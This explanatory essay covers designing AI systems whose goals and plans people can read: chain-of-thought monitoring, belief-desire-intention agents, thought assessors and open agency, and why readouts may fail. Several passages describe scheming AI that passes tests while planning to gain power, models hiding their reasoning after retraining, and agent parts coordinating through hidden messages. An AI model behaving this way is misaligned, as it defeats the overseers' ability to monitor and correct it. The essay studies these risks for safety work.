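# Designing AI systems whose motives and plans can be read, and the limits of that approach

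## What reading an AI's motives and plans would require

Some AI safety researchers propose building advanced AI systems whose goals and intended actions people can read while the systems run. A monitor, either a person or a second AI, would follow this *readout* and stop the system before it carried out a harmful plan. Without a readout, developers have to test a system on many tasks and infer from its behaviour how it will act elsewhere.

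A useful comparison is the speed governor, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined in *On Governors* (1868) as the part of a machine that keeps the machine's velocity nearly uniform. In James Watt's governor for steam engines, the engine spins heavy balls hung on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage narrows the steam valve. This correction is proportional to the error *e*, the gap between the desired speed and the actual one. Later governors, as the James Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Governors and Feedback Control* (2015) explains, add a term that grows with the accumulated error. The correction becomes k₁e + k₂∫e dt, and the engine settles at exactly the set speed. Maxwell also showed how to determine whether a governor would be stable by writing the equations of motion for small errors and checking that every root of a certain polynomial has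 a negative real part.

The arrangement is dependable for four reasons. The governor measures a single quantity, the engine's speed. The spindle physically connects the balls to the engine, so they cannot hang low while the engine races. The engineer knows which speed is too fast. The valve closes before the engine can run away.

A car's speedometer also has to meet a numerical standard, set by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe in *UN Regulation No 39* (2025). At the test speeds, the displayed speed V₁ and the true speed V₂ must satisfy 0 ≤ V₁ − V₂ ≤ 0.1 V₂ + 4 km/h. At a true speed of 120 km/h, for example, the display may show anything from 120 to 136 km/h. Inspectors check this with ordinary tyres at their normal pressure, using instruments accurate to 0.5 per cent. Because the error has a known limit and a known direction, a driver who trusts the display will drive at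 or slightly below the speed it shows.

Little of this carries over to an AI's motives. A motive has no unit, and a system may have several that conflict or that apply only in certain situations. Nothing like a spindle connects what a system writes about its aims to the aims themselves. Designers can partly define the limit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), expects that sabotage, attempts to take over the world and other clear cases of an AI going rogue would flagrantly violate most reasonable instructions, though he allows that some cases are subtler. The brake is the easiest part to reproduce, because a computer can halt a program almost at once. Engineers have also built software governors for AI agents. *Gubernaut* (2026) describes a controller that follows fixed rules and logs what it sensed and did each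 turn. But that controller regulates an agent's simulated affect, and its log records only the controller's operation and contains no information about the agent's goals.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that the ability to stop a machine is of limited use without information about what it is doing. He gave the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he receives no signals about his body's position. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have the off switch in his hand but not know when to use it until too late.

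### How a language model works

Most current work on readouts concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer combines a token's list with information from the tokens before it, multiplies the result by large tables of fixed numbers called *weights*, and passes the revised list to the next layer. The numbers computed in these steps are the model's *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one.

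In symbols, if h₀ is a token's list of numbers on entry, layer *l* computes hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁, earlier tokens), where fₗ is the operation that the layer's weights define. After L layers, the probabilities are softmax(W h_L), where W is another table of weights and softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one. One run from input to output is called a *forward pass*. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 forward passes.

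The weights come from training. In the first stage, called pretraining, a training program shows the network a vast amount of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the scores derive from people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a lecture at Gresham College, Jones (2026) stressed that a system trained this way learns a statistical approximation of what people appeared to prefer, rather than learning human values directly.

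Developers choose how a model is scored during training, but they don't write a goal into its weights. Training strengthens whatever tendencies earn high scores, and these may not match the goal the developers had in mind.

Developers also train models to write out intermediate reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The model takes its own earlier text as input on every later forward pass, so the chain serves as working memory that a person can read. When surrounding software executes some of the model's output as commands, for example to run code or send a message, the model becomes an *agent*, and its chain of thought may contain the plan for what it does next. The chain is an *interpretable bottleneck* to the extent that information must pass through it in readable form to affect what follows. A model can also carry several steps of reasoning forward in its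 activations alone, which researchers call *latent reasoning*. The system's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest series of computations that passes through no readable point.

### Visible numbers, unreadable meaning

Anyone with a copy of a model can print every weight and record every activation. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gathers several older explanations of why this helps so little. Rodvold observed in 1999 that a neural network's weights and connections give developers little explicit information about why it produced a certain result. Kurd explained why in 2005: the network's behaviour is spread across the weights, and no single weight means much to an observer.

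A programmer writes each line of an ordinary program for a purpose and can usually say what that purpose was. Training instead produces a network through a huge number of small adjustments, each of which improved a score and none of which came with an explanation. *Why not just read the AI’s thoughts?*, a page from the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes modern AIs as "grown, rather than crafted".

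A thought experiment in MIRI's survey illustrates how people could have full access to a system without understanding it. Suppose engineers copied a whole human brain into a computer. They could search every bit of the copy with database tools, but it would still be mostly a black box because neuroscientists do not yet know how the brain works.

### Instruction, plan and motive

An *instruction* is what a person tells a system to do. A *plan* is a sequence of intended actions, together with the results the system expects from them. *The Concept of Criticality in AI Safety* (2022) describes an agent that receives the instruction "Get me a cup of tea!" and forms the subgoal of filling the water boiler. After filling it, the agent looks at the situation again and forms the next subgoal, switching the boiler on. Such an agent never holds a complete plan, so a monitor can read only its next step.

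A *motive* is what a system steers toward across situations, regardless of its instructions. For example, two tea-making agents might have the same instructions and take the same first steps, but training has left one steering toward giving people what they asked for and the other toward high ratings. Their plans look alike until the boiler breaks down on a day when the user rates the service before tasting the tea, and the second agent serves cold water. Reading that agent's motive would have let someone predict this before the agent had planned it, while reading its plan would have revealed it only shortly before it happened.

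Carlsmith's case for understanding motives rests on a problem he calls "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can safely test an AI only in situations where bad behaviour would be survivable, but they need to know how it behaves when it has a real opportunity to do irreversible damage. He still sees value in behavioural testing, since people understand one another almost entirely through behaviour, and researchers can run far more controlled experiments on an AI than on any human being, at computer speed and often at low cost. His worry is the special case of a *scheming* AI, which behaves well under test as part of a strategy for gaining power later. A sufficiently capable schemer would produce the same test results as a trustworthy system, so telling the two apart would require evidence other than behaviour, which a readout might provide.

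Developers can obtain a readout by design or by analysis. A system is *transparent by construction* if its designers built and trained it so that the information driving its actions must pass through a form people understand. The alternative is to train a network in the ordinary way and study its activations afterwards. Designing for transparency restricts what the system can do internally and may reduce its performance. Analysis doesn't make the system less capable, but researchers have to find where the relevant information sits, and they may miss some of it.

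### Six requirements

The spindle in Watt's engine meets several requirements at once, and nobody has to list them. An AI has no equivalent part, so its designers must meet each requirement separately.

*Coverage* means that the readout captures everything important to the system's actions. It fails, for example, when a group of AI agents exchange messages in English but pass the real plan through a shared memory of unlabelled numbers. Carlsmith lists hiding information in a shared memory bank as one way the parts of a system could coordinate unseen. He also points out that developers may add an opaque memory for innocent reasons, since it could make the system faster or cheaper.

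A complete readout can still be false. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a readout reports the factors that actually produced the behaviour. Carlsmith gives the example of a company whose employees write memos to explain their plans. The memos make the company easy to understand only if they reflect what drives its decisions. If managers decide on other grounds and have the memos written to look respectable, an auditor who reads every page will be misled. He notes that current models' chains of thought are often unfaithful. One way to check is to edit the written reasoning and see whether the behaviour changes as the edit implies.

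People must also be able to understand what they read. MIRI gives the example of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. If it has hundreds of variables that match no familiar human concept, it may be no clearer than a large neural network, even though Bayesian networks have a reputation for transparency. Carlsmith worries about a harder version of this problem, in which systems more intelligent than people use concepts that people cannot grasp at all.

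Wiener's main concern was timeliness. He accepted that people might, in principle, come to understand any machine they built, but he worried that they might do so long after it had finished its task. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If an AI agent acts within seconds, a correct reading of its plans that takes an hour comes too late to prevent a mistake.

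Reading an AI's motives and plans also requires *stability under further training*, which engineers never needed from governors because governors do not learn. Developers retrain AI systems constantly, and each round can change how the readout relates to the system's real aims. Suppose a monitor finds a plan to cheat in a model's chain of thought, and the developers train the model until such plans no longer appear. The model may have stopped cheating or just stopped writing the plans down. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* raises the worry that retraining teaches an AI to hide its thoughts.

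The last requirement is a *known error rate*. A monitor may catch 95 of 100 harmful plans that testers planted, but that doesn't establish what share it would catch of the plans a system forms by itself. Test results carry over to real use only where someone understands what causes them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes this point with car crash tests. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers know how velocity, acceleration and construction determine the damage. Nobody knows which variables matter for AI models, so a good test score sets no reliable bound on the risk in other conditions. The direction of the error also matters. A readout built to the speedometer standard would sometimes overstate the danger but never understate it. However, where harmful plans are very rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false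 alarms than true ones.

Deception makes the error rate harder to establish. UNECE's regulation has anti-tampering rules for the odometer but none for the speedometer, probably because used-car sellers gain from a false mileage, while drivers gain little from a false speed. Carlsmith observes that very few sciences have to deal with a subject that is trying to make the scientist wrong. An error rate measured on AI systems with nothing to hide might not hold for one that conceals its aims.

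The requirements also conflict with each other. A short summary in plain words is quick to read and easy to understand, but it leaves out information. Including everything would take a full record of the activations, which no person can read.

### Capability against transparency

MIRI's 2013 survey presented what it called a common view. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and being able to inspect its workings gives people more ways to verify that it is reliable, but many of the most powerful methods are among the least transparent. The survey quotes Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that neural networks and similar methods predict well but are usually hard to interpret, while rule systems, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but usually predict less well. It also cites a chart by Schultz and Cronin that plots four AI methods by robustness and transparency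 and shows the same pattern, though it notes that four methods are a tiny sample.

Logic-based AI, in which programmers write the system's knowledge as statements with exact meanings, was at the transparent end of the range. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that such software meets its specification, and they have done so for parts of flight control systems and pacemakers. According to the survey, these proofs cover only the conditions that the specification's writer thought of. In the CICS project, an often-cited commercial success, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system.

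MIRI therefore proposed putting disproportionate effort into transparent methods, and into techniques for making opaque methods more transparent, such as extracting readable rules from a trained network. It then raised doubts about its own scheme. A logic-based system with 200 rules may be easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but it might not be at 100,000 of each, since one can at least query the network for the probability of a given claim. Transparency may also depend partly on the display rather than the system. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down a civilian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, partly because its weapons system's interface was unclear.

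The common view has held up well on capability, since the strongest systems today are neural networks. Its claim about transparency needs amending, because since late 2024 "reasoning" models have produced long traces that at least look readable. MIRI's scale from black box to transparent has no exact place for an opaque network that writes out much of its working in English.

### Three routes

Carlsmith sorts the ways of making AI more transparent by how they deal with the opacity of trained networks.

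He calls the route closest to current practice *open agency*, which means building a readable agent out of parts that remain opaque. The main example is agents that reason in a chain of thought. Another is researcher Eric Drexler's idea of having many narrow systems, each with its own task, together do the work of one general agent. A company is more open than a single brain in this sense, because its employees write down their plans.

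Carlsmith has two objections to this route. The first is that it may not be feasible. Developers might fail to make the written reasoning faithful, or very high levels of capability might be out of reach for a system that has to think in human terms. The opaque parts might also have aims of their own and coordinate, either by hiding messages in innocent-looking text or just by predicting how the other parts will reason. Designers could respond by using parts too weak to coordinate like this. Carlsmith suggests that a company staffed entirely by copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023, writing text that people can read, might be safe for this reason. With stronger parts, designers would have to paraphrase messages to remove hidden codes and block every other channel between the parts. Even then, messages that each look harmless could together form a harmful plan, so a monitor would need to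 follow the whole exchange.

Carlsmith's other objection is that a rival who drops the demand for readable reasoning and optimises the whole system for results alone can plausibly reach the same capability sooner and for less money. His best guess is that open agency will eventually carry a significant disadvantage, which grows as designers put more of the essential thinking into the readable part. He thinks the disadvantage may sometimes be worth accepting, because customers want systems they can understand and steer, and because even occasional, expensive work from a trusted AI would help researchers make other systems safe.

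The second route, *interpretability*, tries to make the networks themselves less opaque. Some methods try to explain in detail the mechanisms inside a network. Others work from the top down, looking for signs of a particular property without explaining the whole. To rule out a hidden motive, researchers must be confident that they have missed nothing important. Carlsmith judges the detailed methods to be very far from that and the top-down methods poorly suited to it. He also raises a deeper doubt, that some of what networks compute may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow. But he thinks AI systems could speed up interpretability research more than most other research, because experiments show fairly clearly whether a method works.

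The remaining route, a *new paradigm*, would replace trained networks with some method that people understand from the start. One version would return to something like ordinary programming, where engineers know the mechanism because they designed it. Carlsmith concedes that no such method comes close to rivalling machine learning. Developers might delay the switch until they are about to build systems far more intelligent than people, and by then AI researchers might have found a suitable method. He considers this route by far the most speculative of the three and thinks it offers very little to anyone trying to build a more transparent system in the near term.

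## Writing the goal and the planner down explicitly

Programmers were building agents with readable goals decades before large language models existed. They stored the goal as an entry in the program's memory, separate from its knowledge of the world, and wrote a separate piece of code, the *planner*, to find actions that would achieve the goal. An observer could read the entry, and because the planner took its goal from the same place, the readout was closely tied to the program's behaviour. Carlsmith's new-paradigm route would need something like this on a far larger scale.

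*Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) illustrates the separation with software that picks advertisements. The program lists every advertisement it could show next and filters out the illegal ones, such as gambling advertisements when the viewer is a minor. For each of the rest, a predictive model (or *world model*) estimates what would happen if the program showed it, and a reward metric chosen by the owner scores the estimate. The program shows the advertisement with the highest score. In symbols, it picks the action *a* from the legal list L(c) that maximises R(M(c, a)), where c is the current context, M the predictive model and R the reward metric.

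An observer can examine each part separately. R contains the goal, L contains the limits on pursuing it, and M contains the program's predictions about the world. If the company decides to reward customer satisfaction instead of profit, engineers can replace R without changing M. In an ordinary trained network, the goal, limits and predictions are mixed together in the weights.

### The belief-desire-intention cycle

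The advertising program makes one choice at a time, but an agent that works towards a goal for minutes or days must also decide when to keep to a plan and when to drop it. Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed a formal design for such agents in the 1990s, drawing on philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human intention. In their *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) architecture, beliefs are stored statements about the world and may be false. Desires are goals the agent could pursue, and intentions are the goals and plans it has committed to.

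Consider a hospital robot that has to carry blood samples to a laboratory. It begins by updating its beliefs from its sensors and messages. It then selects a goal from the available candidates, here delivering the samples and recharging its battery. Next it compares plans for reaching that goal and adopts one. While it carries out the plan, it monitors whether the conditions for success still hold. If one fails, it reconsiders, and either finds another plan or gives up the goal. With B for beliefs, D for desires, I for intentions and P for the plan, each cycle computes:

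B ← revise(B, observation)
D ← options(B, I)
I ← filter(B, D, I)
P ← plan(B, I)

The robot's log for one delivery might look like this:

| Time | Step | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Beliefs | Samples on board; main lift working; battery at 41% |
| 14:02 | Goal selected | Samples in laboratory by 14:20 |
| 14:02 | Goal postponed | Recharge; battery is above the 20% limit |
| 14:02 | Plan adopted | Main lift; expected arrival 14:08 |
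| 14:02 | Plans rejected | Staff lift: arrival 14:06, but no permission. Ramp: arrival 14:15, slower |
| 14:05 | Monitoring | Main lift out of service; current plan impossible |
| 14:05 | Reconsideration | Goal kept; ramp adopted; expected arrival 14:18 |

The rejected plans are especially informative. The robot rejected the staff lift even though it would have been faster, which shows that the permission rule outweighed speed in its planning. The adopted plan alone would not have shown this, because a robot without the rule might also have taken the main lift if the staff lift was busy. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) lists the alternatives an agent considered among the things the agent should report when a supervisor questions it after a mission.

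Their review also describes how BDI agents explain their actions. The agent keeps a log of its past beliefs, goals and actions, and when someone asks about an action, a program selects the entries that account for it. The result resembles the everyday explanation that a boy opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was. These explanations help an investigator afterwards, but to stop a harmful action, a monitor needs the plan entry before the robot moves, as at 14:02 in the example.

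*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) identifies where in the cycle designers can add checks. An adoption filter determines whether a candidate goal becomes an intention, and may require human approval. An execution monitor checks for failed conditions. A reconsideration policy sets how often, and on what signals, the agent plans again. Commitment makes behaviour more predictable and keeps the readout useful. If the robot replanned at every small disturbance, a porter reading its log would constantly see plans it had already abandoned.

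Some agents in this tradition also form goals that nobody gave them. Sado and colleagues describe ARTUE, an agent whose planner produces expected future states along with actions. When events differ from those expectations, ARTUE looks for a hidden fact that would explain why, then generates a new goal to deal with it. An observer would find that goal in the agent's records but not in its original instructions.

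### Showing people a robot's priorities

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether untrained people understood a robot better when they could see its priorities. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked machine that searched a space for humans. Its hand-written plan had six drives: Sleep, Protect Motors, Moving So Look (which kept its head scanning while it moved), Detect Human, Emergency Avoid and Roam. Each drive had a priority and a condition that activated it. The planner reported each part of the plan as it ran, and a display lit up the matching label.

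In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video of the robot. The researchers divided them into two groups matched as closely as possible, giving priority to programming experience and gender. One group of 22 saw only the robot, and the other 23 also saw the display, with no explanation of it. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and what the person in the video was doing. A researcher scored each answer 0, 1 or 2, for a maximum of 6 per person, without knowing which group it came from.

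In the second experiment, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot in person. Over three days, the researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

| Measure | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, live | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, video | 68% | 74% |
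| Said they understood the robot's objective, live | 50% | 89% |
| Said the robot was thinking, video | 36% | 65% |
| Said the robot was thinking, live | 46% | 56% |

The display raised accuracy from under a third of the available points to somewhat over half. Chance alone would rarely produce gains this large (p = 0.0065 for the video and 0.0013 for the live robot). The live result is a little less certain because the researchers could not match the groups in advance, and nine people in the display group had science or engineering degrees, compared with five in the other group. But the matched video groups showed a similar gain, so the difference in degrees is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

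Participants' confidence did not reliably show how well they understood the robot. In the video experiment, 68 per cent of the people without the display said they understood the robot's objective, but their group's average accuracy was only 1.86. Many people who saw the display also misunderstood the robot. Participants with technical degrees thought it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. The display highlighted Sleep whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, yet only one person in the video group worked out that it was sleeping.

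Later work tried other ways of presenting the same information. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, had the robot speak its choices aloud and found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had. Rotsidis, Theodorou and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, showed the plan next to R5 on a phone screen in a study with 45 people. They reported that people who used the app were more willing to trust such a robot in their homes (p = 0.038, from 40 answers), but no more likely to think that it was thinking. Greater trust is a benefit only when the robot deserves it. The results also need caution because the paper is inconsistent about which group used the app and reports a t value of −0.692 with p = 0.01, which cannot both be right.

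All these experiments used a robot with six simple drives and no hidden goals. They show that ordinary people can learn something from a live display of priorities within a few minutes. The researchers did not test whether observers could spot a harmful plan in time to stop it.

### LeCun's architecture

More recent designs keep the separate parts but train most of them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed one in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). A perception module converts what the system senses into a list of numbers, the state s₀. An *actor* proposes a series of actions, a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model predicts the state that would follow each action, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ). A cost module assigns each predicted state a number, with lower numbers for better states, and the actor adjusts its proposal to reduce the total. The system carries out the first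 action or the first few, then plans again.

The goal is in the cost module, which has two parts:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

Engineers write the *intrinsic costs*, ICᵢ, and training does not change them. The *trainable critic* terms, TCⱼ, learn to predict future intrinsic costs, much as a chess player learns to recognise a bad position before losing any pieces. Another module, the *configurator*, adjusts the weights uᵢ and vⱼ to suit the task.

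An observer could read the hand-written terms, the weights and the cost of every step in a plan. For example, if a household robot had an intrinsic cost for applying force near people, and that cost jumped at the seventh step, a monitor could halt the robot before it started. But the observer might not learn what the robot expected to happen at that step. The predicted state s₇ is a list of learned numbers, and LeCun's world model is designed to leave out details it cannot predict, so there may be no picture or sentence that describes s₇.

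LeCun also gives the system a fast mode, in which a trained policy goes straight from perception to action. This saves computation on familiar tasks, as when an experienced driver brakes without deliberating. The system runs no search in this mode, so it produces no plan to read.

### Thought assessors

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like the human brain, proposes scoring each candidate plan on many separate questions. In his model of the brain, one learned system generates thoughts, including plans. A large set of *thought assessors* predicts what each thought will lead to, such as a sweet taste or pain. A simpler, innate system combines the predictions and keeps or discards the thought. For an AI, designers could choose the questions and write the combining rule as ordinary code.

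A purchasing agent might have two plans for getting a lower price: point to the size of its order, or falsely claim that a rival supplier had made a better offer. An assessor for savings might give the honest plan 0.5 and the lie 0.9, while an assessor for deception gives them 0.02 and 0.94. If the code subtracted the deception score from the savings score, a large enough saving could outweigh the lie. Byrnes therefore suggests limiting how much a high score on one question can compensate for a bad score on another, or setting thresholds. For instance, the agent could reject any plan with a deception score above 0.1, however much it saved.

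Byrnes also imagines training 30,000 assessors, one for every word in the dictionary, whose scores would be shown to the programmers but would not affect the agent's choices. He calls this "ersatz interpretability", because the scores cover only questions that someone thought to ask in advance and do not explain how the agent reached its plan.

Scoring each of the agent's drives separately would come closer to revealing its motives. If an agent had separate value estimates for curiosity and helpfulness, an observer could see which one made a plan attractive, even if the plan itself was unintelligible. For the two tea-making agents described earlier, separate estimates for giving people what they asked for and for earning high ratings would show why one agent was willing to serve cold water. But the designers would have to suspect a ratings motive beforehand and include an assessor for it.

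Because the combining rule is ordinary code, people could also change its weights while the agent ran, which would immediately change the plans it preferred. Byrnes compares this to a car's steering wheel, but notes that a driver can see the road, while an AI's current aims are much harder to see. An agent with long-term goals would also have a reason to seize control of the weights.

The assessors are also hard to train. People could label videos in which one character deceives another, but an assessor trained on them might recognise deception by other people without recognising it in the agent's own plans. They could instead label the agent's actions, but then the agent would have to act before its motives are safe. Labellers would catch only some of its lies, so the assessor might learn to detect "I will get caught lying" instead of "I will lie".

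### A box labelled "goal"

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the AI researcher Drew McDermott identified a weakness in explicit designs. Programmers tend to name parts of a program after what they hope those parts will do, and then mistake the name for the achievement. Readers may assume that a procedure called UNDERSTAND understands something. McDermott recommended giving it a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether anyone who read the code still thought so. He thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused needless excitement.

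Even in R5, a simple robot whose labels were not meant to deceive, someone who read only the labels would misjudge two of the drives. The Detect Human drive responds to heat near an obstacle once the robot has travelled far enough from its last detection, and Wortham and colleagues acknowledge that an animal could set it off. The Sleep drive is first in the order of priority, but its priority starts very low and rises over time.

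The hospital robot's goal entry passes McDermott's test as long as the planner uses it. Even if engineers rename the entry G0034, changing its contents from the laboratory to the pharmacy will send the robot to the pharmacy. If engineers then add a learned route ranker trained on satisfaction ratings from the wards, the robot may begin to avoid wards whose patients give low ratings, even when that delays the samples. The goal entry would still name the laboratory and affect where the robot goes, but the route ranker would now drive part of its behaviour. To find this out, engineers would have to keep the goal fixed, vary the ratings and see which routes changed.

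*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (Mikeda and Goertzel, 2026) proposes chat agents whose motives would exist as "inspectable control structure". Mikeda and Goertzel argue that the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model does not explain where desires come from or how they change in strength. In their design, the agent tracks needs such as competence, affiliation and nurturing. The urge to satisfy need *i* is uᵢ = ωᵢφᵢ(tᵢ − nᵢ), where tᵢ is the target level, nᵢ the current level, ωᵢ the need's importance and φᵢ a function that gives large gaps disproportionate weight. The agent chooses an abstract action, such as EmpathizeThenClarify, before it writes any words, and logs the choice.

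An observer could learn much more from this log than from the finished reply. But the number called "nurturing" measures nurturing only if the code that computes it responds to whether the user is being cared for, and EmpathizeThenClarify describes the reply only if the component that writes the text follows that instruction. Engineers would need to test both conditions.

### How learning brings the opacity back

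When the world model is learned, an explicit planner searches through predictions that people may not be able to read. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, note that modern systems develop internal representations that may not translate directly into human vocabulary. Some researchers therefore train systems to translate their explanations into an agreed set of terms, but this translation is also learned and could be wrong. A large world model may also do some planning internally, which the explicit planner's log would not record.

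Learned value functions pose a similar problem. LeCun's critic may give a state a bad score because it predicts an injury, or because the state resembles its training data in some irrelevant way. The observer sees the same number in both cases. Byrnes also worries that a fixed assessor could lose its meaning as the AI learns, because the concepts it first responded to might change.

Searching over plans makes errors in the assessors more dangerous. Suppose a deception assessor misses one deceptive plan in a thousand. A planner that considers 10,000 deceptive plans will then find about ten that pass. If deception helps with the task, those ten may well outscore every honest plan, in which case the agent would choose a deceptive plan despite the assessor's low average error rate. According to Byrnes, the question of whether people could trust the assessors' readings in a very powerful AI is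 essentially equivalent to *inner alignment*, the unsolved problem of making a system's learned goals match the intended ones.

An agent that models its observers could also exploit them. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planning methods that make a robot's goal easier to infer from its behaviour, and show that the same methods can hide the goal or make it clear to one observer while concealing it from another. An accurate internal log would reveal the hidden goal, but a person watching only the robot's movements could be fooled.

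Designers could avoid these problems by writing all the knowledge by hand, but nobody has made that work for broad tasks. The best-known attempt is Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 to record common-sense knowledge as formal statements. Its staff wrote millions of them over several decades, but the system never approached the range of a modern language model. Nowaczyk lists related failures of agents that depend on explicit models: the planner's assumptions turn out to be wrong, the plan goes out of date, or planning takes longer than the situation allows. The hospital robot's log is easy to read partly because the robot deals with little more than lifts, ramps and deadlines.

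### Letting a language model propose and ordinary code decide

Defenders of explicit designs reply that they do not need to write everything by hand. Holtman argues that debates about AI safety overlook older techniques because machine-learning researchers find them unfashionable. A researcher asked for an AI that obeys the law may propose years of work on networks that convert legal texts into rules automatically. A company could instead have programmers and lawyers write the relevant rules into an *expert system*, a 1980s technology that draws conclusions from such rules. Auditors can inspect the rules even if the part of the AI that predicts profits is a black box. This works best where the law concerns facts that the program can check, such as a viewer's age.

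People now make a version of this argument about agents built on language models. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, complains that much current talk of "agentic AI" relabels ideas that agent researchers worked out decades ago, and urges developers to build on that research. Nowaczyk shows how they might do so. A language model suggests hypotheses and drafts plans, providing breadth that hand-written planners lack. Explicit code decides whether to adopt a plan, monitors its execution and determines when to reconsider. In BDI terms, the agent's memory holds its beliefs, its goals and constraints are its desires, and its approved plans and queued commands are its intentions.

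His example is an agent that manages the batteries of a fleet of autonomous electric vehicles. When one vehicle overheats, the language model suggests that recent fast charging and hot weather may have unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes fetching detailed temperature data, simulating the battery and, if the risk is high, reducing the vehicle's power. A verifier compares the explanation with known faults and the plan with company policy. Another component checks that each command has the right format and permitted values, and runs the simulation before anything happens to the vehicle. If the simulated risk exceeds a set limit, a supervisor program authorises a reversible power reduction. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person. Every step goes into a permanent log.

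Nowaczyk offers this as an illustration and reports no measurements, but the design has clear advantages over letting a model act directly. The log contains the actual commands, because the vehicle receives only what passes through the checking code. A monitor also has a definite point at which to intervene, the moment of adoption. A reasoning error by the model cannot trigger a command that the agent has no permission to issue.

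However, the explicit code controls what the agent may do and reveals much less about why the model proposed a given action. The goal entry may say "diagnose the overheating" even though training has left the model aiming for whatever gets its plans approved. Such a model could omit an awkward hypothesis or describe a risky step in reassuring terms, and every command would still satisfy the rules. The checks are also weakest for free text. Code can verify that a requested power reduction is between 0 and 30 per cent, but it can easily verify only that a message to the operator exists and has an acceptable length.

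## Making the system reason in readable text

Rules written in ordinary code can block a language model's command without showing why the model proposed it. To see the reasons, some researchers would make the model also reason in text, so that each intermediate thought must be written out before it can affect the next.

### Thought registers

Zohar Jackson's proposal is the plainest version of this design. He starts with an example of two people, in which Anna can read Ben's mind faster than Ben thinks and can disable him by pressing a button. Jackson argues that Ben could never deliberately harm her, even if he were much cleverer, because nobody forms a complicated plan in a single moment. Ben would first have to want to hurt her, then consider charging at her, then notice that she is too close to the button, and only then work out how to lure her away from it. Anna would press the button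 as soon as he wanted to hurt her.

To give an AI the same limitation, Jackson would build it around *thought registers*, named after the small memories that hold a processor's working numbers. Each register contains a recent thought in English. The network reads the registers, computes the next thought and writes it back, and its neurons keep no memory between steps. All planning has to go through the few registers, each of which holds only a few kilobits. A person checks every thought before allowing the next. Jackson suggests retraining a large language model to work this way and estimates that a strong team could build a reasonably capable version within a year.

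He thinks the limits on size and number are easy to impose and readability is the hard part. His solution is to have the system use English, but he acknowledges that training could turn the English into gibberish or give harmless-looking sentences a second meaning that only the system uses. He would prevent gibberish by penalizing unreadable language, and he thinks double meanings are unlikely because designers would choose a training process that gave no incentive for them. The second answer is optimistic, because training rewards whatever improves performance, and a private shorthand that fits more information into a few kilobits could improve performance while still looking like English.

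### Open agency

In Jackson's design, text connects one step of a model's thinking to the next. In the open agencies Carlsmith describes, text can also connect separate models, as memos connect a company's staff.

For example, four models might plan a city's bus timetable. One forecasts passenger numbers, another drafts timetables, a third estimates costs and the last checks for faults, and they communicate only through memos in English. Besides reading the memos, an investigator could change the forecast for one route from 400 passengers a day to 40 and run the drafting model again. If the new timetable had just as many buses on that route, the forecast had probably not influenced the decision, even if it was cited in the memos. She could also give the cost model the same timetable twice, under different file names, to see whether anything besides the timetable affected its estimate. These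 tests check the connections between the models, but each model is still an ordinary opaque network.

The training method affects whether the memos stay meaningful. If developers train the forecasting model on actual passenger counts, it scores well only when the number in its memo is close to the actual count. If they instead train all four models together on ratings of the finished timetable, training rewards any message that raises the rating, including one people cannot follow. Joint training may well produce better timetables, which is one source of the competitive disadvantage Carlsmith expects open agency to have.

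### The chain of thought in reasoning models

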